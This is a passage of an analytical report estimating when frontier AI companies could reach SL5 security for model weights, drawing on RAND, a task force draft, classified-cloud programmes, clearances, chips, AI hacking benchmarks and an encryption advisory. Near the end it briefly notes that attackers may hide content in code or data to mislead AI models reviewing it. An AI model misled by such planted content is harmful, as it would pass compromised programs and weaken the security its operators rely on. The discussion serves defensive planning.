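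Some of these estimates are for when a company would have the option of SL5, and others are for when SL5 would be in operation, which comes later. If a company had the option in May 2028, as Thiergart hoped, and took six months to activate it, SL5 would be in operation by November 2028. That reduces the gap with RAND's date from 12 months to six. But adding six months to the latest date in the draft standard moves it from the end of 2029 to mid-2030, which widens its gap with Dean's date from 24 months to 30.

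The six-month activation time is also an estimate. Most of the Berkeley participants doubted that a company could reach SL5 that fast even with a huge government budget, but they were not considering a company that had spent years preparing. If preparation saves less time than the Task Force hopes, a company could finish preparing on schedule and still need a year or more to reach SL5.

Several of the dates are deadlines, not forecasts. In the same talk as the three-year goal, Thiergart said that the infrastructure work "needs to happen in one to two years", and thought the effort was already about three years late. Thiergart's reason was that human-level AI might be less than two years away. Thiergart and colleagues also note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Nevo's two to three years is the period over which the White House would coordinate the work. Because these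 dates show when SL5 would be needed or how long a programme would run, they are weaker evidence that engineers could finish in time.

### A target that someone could measure

RAND's definition of SL5 does not provide a way to observe when it has been reached. Some AI-safety researchers use a more precise working definition, under which a top-priority operation by a leading state should fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time over two years.

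This is stricter than Dean's standard, although Dean's 95 per cent looks higher. If the risk of theft is the same in every two-month period, a company with a 95 per cent chance of preventing theft for two months has a 0.95¹² chance of preventing it for two years, or about 54 per cent.

| Standard | Chance of holding out for two months | Chance of holding out for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's: 95 per cent over two months | 95 per cent | 54 per cent |
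| 80 per cent over two years | 98.2 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 90 per cent over two years | 99.1 per cent | 90 per cent |

A company that met Dean's standard in December 2027 would still have to cut its risk to between a third and a sixth of that level to meet the two-year definition. This range is approximate because an attacker's chances of success change over time. For example, a spy who spends a year getting hired is more dangerous in the thirteenth month than in the first. Dean's two months may also cover only the theft itself, and not the preparation for it.

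A number also shows which parts of the work would delay the rest. Nevo gave an example in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and their employer is 98 per cent confident in each of them not to steal the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. To keep this chance at 80 per cent, the company could give full access to only 11 such people, and to keep it at 90 per cent, only five. Even then, the risk from insiders would use up the whole allowance for failure, leaving none for hackers.

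With 50 people, the company would need to be about 99.6 per cent confident in each one to meet the 80 per cent target, and about 99.8 per cent to meet the 90 per cent target. Few employers could justify such confidence. The company would therefore have to wait until it had either tools that let researchers work without reading the weights or vetting good enough to justify that confidence. Under RAND's looser wording, it might declare SL5 before it had either.

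Proving that the company had met the target would take longer still. The company would have to survive 14 independent test attacks in a row to be 95 per cent confident that its defences stop at least 80 per cent of attacks, because 0.8¹⁴ is a little under 5 per cent. Showing that they stop at least 90 per cent would require surviving 29. At the quarterly pace that Nevo proposes for government tests, 14 tests would take three and a half years and 29 would take just over seven. If a company activated SL5 in mid-2030, such tests could not confirm the 80 per cent figure before about the end of 2033. A quarterly exercise is also much smaller than a real top-priority operation, which can last for years.

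The company could instead rely on engineering arguments, as builders of other high-security systems do, and announce SL5 earlier but with less certainty. The choice of proof changes the date by more than the 30 months between the earliest and latest estimates of operation.

A precise target also clarifies the disagreement over whether SL5 is possible. Some people with security experience doubt that any measures could protect a file in daily use against such an operation for two years with even 80 per cent reliability.

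### How far to trust the estimates

The eight rows in the first table come from about four groups: RAND's researchers, the Task Force, the workshop participants and Anthropic. Ladish's figure is RAND's, and Nevo was the first author of the RAND report. Thiergart leads the Task Force and is the first author of its draft standard. Dean's forecast relies partly on the polls. The four groups also overlap. Anthropic's security staff advised both RAND and the Task Force, and Thiergart cited AI 2027 when arguing that SL5 was urgent. Agreement on a date around 2028 or 2029 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent estimates would be.

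Most of these estimates also come from people who want action on SL5. Ladish argued for heavy government involvement and guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. Nevo was proposing a national programme, and the Task Force exists to make SL5 available. Advocates of a programme have reason to say that the work will be slow without one but manageable with one. The five years in RAND's warning and the two to three in Nevo's proposal fit this pattern. Both figures could still be right, since a well-funded national effort might halve the time. But they refer to different end points, so the difference between them does not measure how much time government help would save.

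Advocacy doesn't always push estimates in the same direction. Ladish said he hoped that five years was too long, and Thiergart told the audience that the goal was still achievable "if we try really hard". Both were open about their uncertainty, but their remarks make it difficult to tell what either speaker expected.

Almost none of the sources gives a range of probabilities, so a date of 2028 could mean an even chance of success by then or the best case. The only figure that makes this clear is the 41.5 per cent from the January poll. It comes from about ten people, who were considering one large data centre, which is easier to secure than a whole company.

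None of the estimated dates for SL5 has arrived yet, so no one has a record of accuracy on this subject. The Task Force's goal has hardly come closer. In May 2025 it was three years away. Ten months later, the Task Force was aiming for 2028 or 2029, and the middle of that period was still 34 months away, compared with the 26 months that would have been left on the original schedule. The difference may only reflect looser wording.

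Dean's forecast is the next that can be tested, in April 2027. By then, in the scenario, the leading company has cut the number of people with access to its most important recent research from 2,000 to 300 and raised its protection of weights from 3.3 to 3.8. If the real companies still share their latest research with a thousand or more employees that month, they are very unlikely to secure it against a top-priority operation by the end of the year.

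## How long comparable security programmes took

Amazon and Microsoft each took roughly two to three years to open a cloud for classified US data. These clouds are the closest finished equivalents to an SL5 site, because private companies built them to government security rules and kept them off the public internet. Most published dates for SL5 are based on judgement, so it is useful to check them against how long real programmes took.

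### Clouds for classified data

The CIA asked companies for proposals on 15 June 2012, according to the court ruling *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2013). It wanted an established provider to build it a "custom clone" of the provider's own public cloud. The CIA chose Amazon on 14 February 2013. IBM protested 12 days later, and the dispute lasted until Judge Wheeler ruled for Amazon on 7 October. Nextgov's *CIA's Amazon-Built Cloud Goes Live* (2014) reported that the cloud first went online around the start of August 2014. In February 2015 the CIA's chief information officer said it had reached "final operational capability", according to AIwire's *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud* (2015).

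The programme therefore took about 26 months from the request to first use, and 32 months to full capability. Nearly 16 of those months went on choosing a supplier and settling the dispute, neither of which an AI company building for itself would need to do. First use came 10 months after the ruling, though Amazon had probably done some of the work before then, since the CIA let it resume work in March 2013.

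Microsoft announced a cloud for Secret data in October 2017 and opened it to selected customers in April 2019, according to Microsoft's list of announcements. FedScoop reported that the company had said it would have the Pentagon's approval for Secret data by the end of March 2019. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503* announced the approval, apparently around March 2020. If so, the approval came about a year late and about 29 months after Microsoft first announced the cloud.

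A company can also finish a secure building months before it is allowed to hold classified data there. By 7 December 2020 Microsoft had recently completed its Top Secret cloud and was still seeking accreditation, according to the news report *Microsoft launches Azure Government Top Secret cloud to handle classified data*. The cloud opened to customers on 16 August 2021, in facilities accredited under ICD 705, the rules for SCIFs. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* (2021) also mentions a separate approval for the computer systems. Getting both approvals took about eight months after construction. An official also has to approve a SCIF's construction security plan before building starts.

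None of these sites was designed for frontier AI. Amazon won the CIA cloud contract with a bid of about $149 million, and it now plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for the US government, including in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions. The project would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, and Amazon plans to break ground in 2026. Its completion date will be much better evidence of how long SL5 would take than anything from the 2010s.

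### Clearances

Top Secret clearances have become faster. In the first quarter of 2026, the government took an average of 148 days from start to finish on its highest-risk cases, which include Top Secret, down from 220 days in the summer of 2025 but still above the target of 75 days. Both averages come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

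Contractors' employees, the closest match to AI company staff, wait longer. ClearanceJobs reports that a first Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days across all cases. Officials spend 20 days starting the case, 97 investigating and 126 deciding, so more than half the wait comes after the investigation.

Agencies avoid much of this delay by letting people start work after a preliminary check. For high-risk jobs, that check took about 24 days in the spring of 2026. It relies on partial evidence such as clean forms and fingerprints, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). A company could reasonably use it for ordinary researchers. It would be a poor way to choose custodians of the weights, because a planted agent would probably pass.

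Waiting times can also get much worse. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), a senator recalled that a Top Secret clearance had taken about two years when the backlog reached some 750,000 cases. The Pentagon has been developing a new computer system for vetting since 2016, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, and still had parts of it to deliver in mid-2026. The leading AI companies would probably add only a few thousand people to a queue of more than 100,000, so they would hardly lengthen it, but any new backlog would delay their staff's clearances.

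### Rules and the people who enforce them

The Pentagon's programme to check its contractors' cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), has taken far longer than any of the clouds. The Pentagon established it in 2019, but the main rule took effect only in December 2024, and the requirements could enter contracts from November 2025, according to Purdue MEP's *Understanding the CMMC Phase-In Plan*. Contractors could assess themselves at first, but many would have needed an outside assessor from November 2026. On 13 July, the Pentagon halted that phase and ordered a 60-day review, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). The suspension was still in place on 31 August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*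 (2026).

The Pentagon suspended phase 2 of CMMC because government research suggested that the rule would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). This objection would be weaker against an SL5 rule, which would cover a handful of very rich firms, whereas CMMC covers many small ones. Despite the suspension, most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

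Mitch and colleagues looked for what makes security rules work. They say they examined seven American regimes, though their table lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, contractors that hold classified information, defence contractors' networks, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They conclude that a regime needs an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and the ability to impose penalties or withdraw benefits. It also helps to match the burden to the risk and consult the firms involved.

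Several of the regimes stalled because one of these was missing:

- **Authority.** The electricity industry set up a body to write voluntary reliability rules after a huge blackout in 1965. Some utilities ignored them, and the body could not impose penalties until Congress acted in 2005.
- **Staff.** The office that enforces health-record rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. At one point it had 60. The federal cloud programme approved providers so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones.
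- **Reliable checks.** Some scanning tools for payment-card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- **Current requirements.** The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found it irrelevant.

The last problem would be worse for AI, because a rule could be out of date within a year. Staffing would probably delay an SL5 regime first, because its inspectors would have to understand both AI data centres and state espionage. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regimes produced the best security, because too little data is public, so their cases are better evidence of what delays compliance than of what stops attackers.

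The same study included interviews in early 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Interviewees were asked which of RAND's security measures AI companies find hardest and what only the government can offer. Their answers suggested that the government could help with standards, intelligence, penetration testing and vetting. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during a change of administration.

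### Chips

NVIDIA announced Hopper, its first generation of GPUs with confidential computing, in March 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024. It presented the Vera Rubin system as in production in early 2026. New generations have arrived about two years apart, and a company that asks for a feature too late for one has to wait for the next. Encryption of the links between GPUs went from absent in Hopper to covering a whole rack in Vera Rubin, two generations later. Many customers wanted this feature. Protection against someone who opens up the chip has a smaller market, so a chip maker might give it a lower priority.

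### A worked estimate

These durations combine into a rough schedule. Suppose a company starts a fully funded SL5 programme in January 2027, and the government agrees to help with vetting and testing. The company works in parallel on the building, the chips, the staff, and the software for an isolated network. It then has to install everything, move its work in, and let government testers attack the system. Each row gives a time in months.

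| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building: design and permits | 3 | 6 | 12 | Assumed |
| Building: construction | 10 | 18 | 36 | CIA cloud from ruling to first use; AIwire's upper limit for building that cloud; double that for a larger, shielded site |
| Building: accreditation | 3 | 8 | 11 | Quick self-certification, assumed; Microsoft's Top Secret cloud; its Secret cloud from preview to approval |
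| Chips: wait for a suitable generation | 24 | 36 | 48 | One, one and a half, and two generations |
| Chips: delivery in volume | 3 | 6 | 12 | Assumed |
| Staff: new rules for vetting | 0 | 12 | 24 | Existing powers suffice; assumed; one full Congress |
| Staff: clearances | 5 | 8 | 24 | Latest government average; contractor average; worst backlog |
| Software: tools and workflows | 18 | 30 | 48 | Assumed, given Anthropic's doubts about one to two years |
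| Installation and activation | 3 | 6 | 12 | The Task Force's range, then double its upper end |
| Government test attacks and repairs | 3 | 6 | 12 | One, two and four quarterly rounds |

Steps within a track depend on one another, so their times add up. The tracks themselves overlap, so only the slowest one counts:

total = longest of (building, chips, staff, software) + installation + testing

| Months | Fast | Middle | Slow |
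|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 16 | 32 | 59 |
| Chips | 27 | 42 | 60 |
| Staff | 5 | 20 | 48 |
| Software | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Installation and testing | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| **Total** | **33** | **54** | **84** |
| Finished, if begun in January 2027 | October 2029 | July 2031 | January 2034 |

The middle case ends about a year after the latest published date for SL5 in operation. The option of SL5, which needs only the four tracks, would be ready in April 2029 in the fast case and July 2030 in the middle case. The Task Force hopes to have it by the end of 2029.

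The total depends most on how long the company waits for a suitable chip. With everything else at its middle value, the programme takes 44 months if the chips come in the next generation and 66 if they take two generations, a difference of 22 months. No other input changes the total by more than nine months. Slow construction, for example, adds eight months, while fast construction saves none because the company would still be waiting for chips.

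A company might do without better chips and rely on guards and shielding to keep attackers away from the hardware. That would save only 10 months in the middle case, because the building would then take the longest. The system would also lack a protection that RAND and the draft standard call for, so calling it SL5 would be harder to justify.

State help with vetting would make a company's security more believable, but in the middle case it would not shorten the programme. A company that used only private checks would still need 54 months, because the staff track has 22 months to spare. State help could also cause delay. If new vetting rules took six years, about as long as CMMC took to reach contracts, the staff track would last 80 months and the whole programme 92.

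The January 2027 start date does not account for work already under way. Thiergart and colleagues say that chip providers are among the decision-makers who advise the Task Force. If one of them is already designing the necessary features, the chip track could be much shorter than in the table. But a programme scheduled from middle estimates is more likely to finish late than early, because a delay on any track can hold up the whole programme.

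### Where the comparison is weak

Amazon and Microsoft copied their own working products. The CIA's evaluators accepted only bidders already running a large public cloud, and the winner had to reproduce it on separate premises. No company has a working SL5 laboratory to copy. AI companies also change their software constantly and replace their chips every year or two, so a site could need new approvals before the first ones were complete.

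The clouds also relied on a decades-old legal framework. Agencies could clear staff, accredit rooms and punish people who leaked secrets, and they had dedicated funding for this. An AI company protecting its own model has none of these powers, though it can spend more than the CIA did and decide faster.

Most of the programmes also had easier security goals. CMMC protects sensitive but unclassified information. Secret and Top Secret clouds face hostile states, but nobody has published evidence that they could stop a top-priority OC5 operation. If they could not, SL5 would take at least as long as those clouds did, because the company would have to build the same things and then improve on them.

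The choice of examples probably also makes the estimate too optimistic. The clouds are well documented partly because they succeeded and their makers wanted customers to know. Unfinished programmes, such as the government's vetting system, have no end date to put in a table. Launch dates can also come before full approval. When AWS announced its Secret region in 2017, three years after its Top Secret one, it wrote that the region "will be assessed and accredited".

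### What an emergency programme could speed up

Wartime governments have built very large facilities faster than the table's fast case. Construction of the B Reactor at Hanford, which made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, began in October 1943, and the reactor was running by September 1944. Wartime urgency shortened construction, but it did not make vetting reliable. British officials had cleared Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union from inside the project.

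The American COVID-19 vaccine programme saved time in 2020 mainly by running steps in parallel. The government paid companies to make doses before trials had shown that the vaccines worked. The regulator still wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose, and more money could not shorten that wait. Money cannot speed up test attacks on an SL5 site either, because an attacker who needs six months to win an employee's trust also needs six months in a test.

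An emergency order could remove most of the legal and administrative delays in the estimate. If it brought every building and staff input down to its fast value, the building would take 16 months instead of 32 and the staff 5 instead of 20, but the middle total would still be 54 months because of the chips. The government could use the Defense Production Act to have chips delivered to SL5 customers first. If that cut delivery from six months to three, the total would fall to 51 months.

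*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about what money cannot speed up. It draws on a year of research into how a national AI project might operate and on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including data-centre builders and former intelligence officers. It argues that essential infrastructure has lead times of years, that chips cannot be redesigned quickly, and that a project would need a new data centre with security built in from the start. Harris and Harris want the government to act early, which gives them a reason to stress long delays, but the two-year gaps between chip generations support their argument about delays.

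Harris and Harris also describe a supply-chain problem that the estimate leaves out. American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, and companies make and package most AI chips in Taiwan, where an American emergency order has no force. They expect moving these supply chains to the United States to take years. If SL5 required that move, it would be a fifth track and could easily be the slowest.

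## How AI hacking and AI-written defences change the estimate

The 54-month schedule, based on past programmes, assumes that attackers stay as capable as they are today. But RAND's top class of attacker has expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and its tools presumably improve as public hacking tools do. A finished system can then fall below SL5 without being changed.

RAND's experts already gave state operations the top score for finding and using zero-days, while crime syndicates scored 4 and professional opportunists 2. By making zero-days easier to find, AI therefore helps weaker attackers most and mainly makes SL3 harder to hold. For SL5, the number of operations may matter more than zero-days. An OC5 operation takes about 1,000 people, which limits how many a state can run. If AI agents did most of the work, a state could run more operations.

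Small improvements in attackers' tools also compound against a layered defence. If better tools raise an attacker's chance of breaking each of eight independent layers from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of breaking all eight rises from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 17.

### Tests of AI as an attacker

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

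Most of these benchmarks test exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitGym gives a model a description of one of 898 real flaws in the Linux kernel, a browser's JavaScript engine and other programs, and the model must exploit that flaw to run its own code. The test switches off standard protections, so a high score may overstate how well the attacks would work on a hardened machine. ExploitBench leaves those protections on but covers only 41 flaws, all in the JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview scored much higher than earlier models on both.

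Tests on simulated networks come closer to a real operation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) places a model on a network of several machines, where it must find the whole path to a goal on its own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these simulations. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. In end-to-end tests by the security company Irregular, the later Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent of runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

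In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend as well, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Over the 54 months of the middle schedule, capabilities would grow about 108 times with an eight-month doubling time and about 2,900 times with a 4.7-month doubling time. Neither figure is a forecast, but engineers who start in January 2027 have to design against the attackers of July 2031 while knowing very little about them.

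Some experts thought the early alarm about Mythos was excessive. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that, a month after the model's release, the cybersecurity industry's reaction was more measured than that of governments. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that people still had to direct the models and check their results. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Epoch AI explains that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks were too easy to show differences between the best models.

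Later models have weakened the point about human direction. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets the 2025 version of that threshold, quoted by the newsletter AI Lab Watch, if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. If OpenAI was still using that definition, Astra needed very little direction.

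These tests cover only the digital part of an OC5 operation. Taking over a simulated network does not show that a model can recruit an employee, get past a guard or move terabytes out of an isolated building.

### The December warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The NSA did not name the companies or the weakened methods (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

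Outsiders have tried to infer the methods from the NSA's accompanying guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves but not for RSA. Both are public-key methods, which computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign data. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds support for this in Google's plans for Chrome. The browser will stop trusting some certificates that use P-256, the most common of these curves, but keep trusting equivalent certificates that use 2,048-bit RSA.

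The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, none of the listed methods is approved for national-security systems, and the guidance doesn't describe them as broken. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects conflicting signals. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director who contributed to the SL5 draft standard, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

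Valsorda suggests that "not widespread" could describe an attack that few organisations can afford. A company aiming at SL5 would still have to worry about such an attack. If breaking one important key cost $10 million, that would be only 1 per cent of an OC5 operation's maximum budget.

Many of the measures in Thiergart and colleagues' draft rely on cryptography. The table shows what would happen if a company's equipment used 256-bit curves and those curves failed.

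| SL5 measure | What the cryptography does | Consequence of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between sites | Sets up secret keys | An attacker could read traffic, including traffic recorded earlier |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Sets up keys and identifies each chip | Someone who tapped a cable could read data or impersonate a chip |
| Attestation | Signs a report that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | A fake machine could obtain the key to the weights |
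| Signed programs in the weight enclave | Proves that staff approved a program | An attacker could forge the approval, but would still have to get the program inside |
| Encrypted drives | Scrambles the data with a secret key | Little, unless staff send that key by an affected method |
| Air gap, hardware cap on outgoing data, shielding, guards | Nothing | None directly |

Losing attestation would probably be the most serious, because it protects the key to the weights. The links between sites are also vulnerable, since the draft's paired encryption devices do not help if both use the same broken method. But a spy who had recorded traffic on those links would mostly gain research ideas, because large transfers of weights travel on drives.

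Key exchange is easier to repair than signatures. Software that combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method is already widely available, and Valsorda recommends moving to it at once. Post-quantum signatures are much less widely supported, and hardware can be even harder to fix. Garrett notes that most Trusted Platform Modules (small chips that hold a computer's identity key) more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. If an affected signature method is built into an AI accelerator's silicon, the company may have to wait for a new chip. In the worked schedule, waiting two chip generations instead of one and a half lengthens the programme from 54 months to 66.

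An SL5 project also can't rely on the federal timetable. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 set deadlines for the most important systems of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. Both dates fall after the Task Force's target date for having the option of SL5. Soghoian reports that NIST is preparing a faster schedule for retiring the old methods.

The new methods may also need replacing one day. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that its unreleased models had found on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. According to Sabin, independent cryptographers judged that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The NSA wants systems whose owners can quickly swap one algorithm for another, but on an SL5 chip, a mechanism that lets the owner replace the signature method also gives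 an attacker a new target.

### What AI has done for defenders

AI has already helped defenders find flaws on a large scale. Epoch AI counted publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw.

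It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in free use, so defenders were also searching much harder. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. At curl, a heavily audited software library that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is more in judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms.

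The curl result may be good news for SL5. It could mean that a modest amount of code, searched repeatedly with good tools, starts to run out of flaws that those tools can find. The draft standard calls for as little software as possible in a weight enclave, so a company could search all of it in the same way. Searching all the software a company runs would be much harder because, according to Nevo, a leading laboratory's code can reach billions of lines.

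Finding a flaw doesn't improve security until staff install the fix. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. SL5 slows patching because every program has to pass testing and receive a signature before it enters the enclave, and no network connection can bring in an urgent update. Isolation makes a flaw harder to reach, but an attacker who gets inside may have longer to exploit it.

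Rewriting C code in Rust could remove most memory errors, but it wouldn't fix faulty logic or careless configuration. Nevo treats automated rewriting as a research topic, not a product companies can already buy. A translation also has to preserve what the old program did, including undocumented behaviour.

Machine-checked proofs offer stronger protection because a proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers completed the original proof in 2009 after about 20 person-years. At that rate, 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years. AI could cut this drastically, since frontier models have now solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. People would still have to decide what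 to prove. A correct proof that a program never sends the weights over the network would not rule out the weights leaking through the timing of its replies.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on secure code generation fifth in importance, ahead of formal verification, but did not place it among the six most cost-effective areas. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index explicitly tests defence, by asking models to write rules that detect attacks.

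AI-written defences also depend on the AI being trustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may hide content in code or data to mislead the models that review it. An attacker who corrupted the reviewing model could affect every program it checked.

### Whether AI shortens the work

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, expects AI to speed up some security work dramatically before SL5 becomes necessary. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests that companies should perhaps start with work that AI won't speed up much and work that makes later automation possible. Stein-Perlman still thinks that completing the whole process in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. These are informed impressions from conversations with security people, not measurements.

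The table applies the idea to the main requirements. The last column is a judgement based on how much of each job is done at a computer.

| Requirement | What AI could speed up | What would still take time | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for the isolated network | Writing, rewriting and checking code | Finding out whether researchers can work with them | Large |
| Proofs of critical software | Finding the proofs | Deciding what to prove | Large |
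| Screening of incoming data | Research on detectors | Keeping up with attackers who also use AI | Uncertain |
| Secure chips | Design and checking | Agreement with the chip maker, manufacture, delivery | Small to moderate |
| Shielded buildings | Drawings and paperwork | Construction and inspection | Small |
| Staff vetting | Sorting records | Legal authority, interviews, access to government files | Small |
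| Test attacks | Repeated digital attacks | Physical break-ins and attempts to recruit staff | Moderate |

AI saves the most time on work that does not determine the finishing date. In the worked schedule, cutting the software work from 30 months to 10 leaves the total at 54 months, because the company is still waiting for chips. If AI helped a chip maker fit the new features into its next generation of chips, the total would fall to 44 months, and constructing the building would then take the longest.

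Stein-Perlman's advice therefore suits chips, buildings and vetting, but putting off the software is risky. Suppose a company starts the software two years late. If AI cuts the work to 10 months, the company loses no time. If the work still takes 30 months, the programme takes 66 months instead of 54. A sensible compromise would be to build prototypes early, so researchers can find out which restrictions they can tolerate, and leave most of the routine coding until later.

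AI might also speed up proving that SL5 works. AI agents could attempt 14 digital attacks in a few weeks, whereas 14 quarterly tests would take three and a half years. But attacks by the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so 14 failed attacks would be weaker evidence than 14 independent ones.

Nevo is more worried about who will benefit first. Attackers can use a new tool against existing flaws immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval, coordinate with others and then deploy it on critical systems. Defenders do seem able to move quickly when the product is easy to buy. By Nevo's figures, the share of companies using AI-powered security management rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024. But buying such a product takes much less effort than replacing the software on a training cluster.

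Leading AI companies are better placed than most defenders because they have their strongest models first. They can use a new model to search their own code for flaws before releasing it, as Anthropic let selected organisations do with Mythos Preview. This head start may be short. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think such capabilities can be kept from malicious users. The head start would also end at once if a state stole an unreleased model.

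Stein-Perlman and Nevo could both be right, because they address different periods. AI may make an SL5 site ready sooner, but also make the company easier to steal from until then. A company counting on AI's help would therefore still need to take RAND's urgent steps now, such as reducing the number of people and machines that can read the weights. Few of those steps require new chips or buildings.
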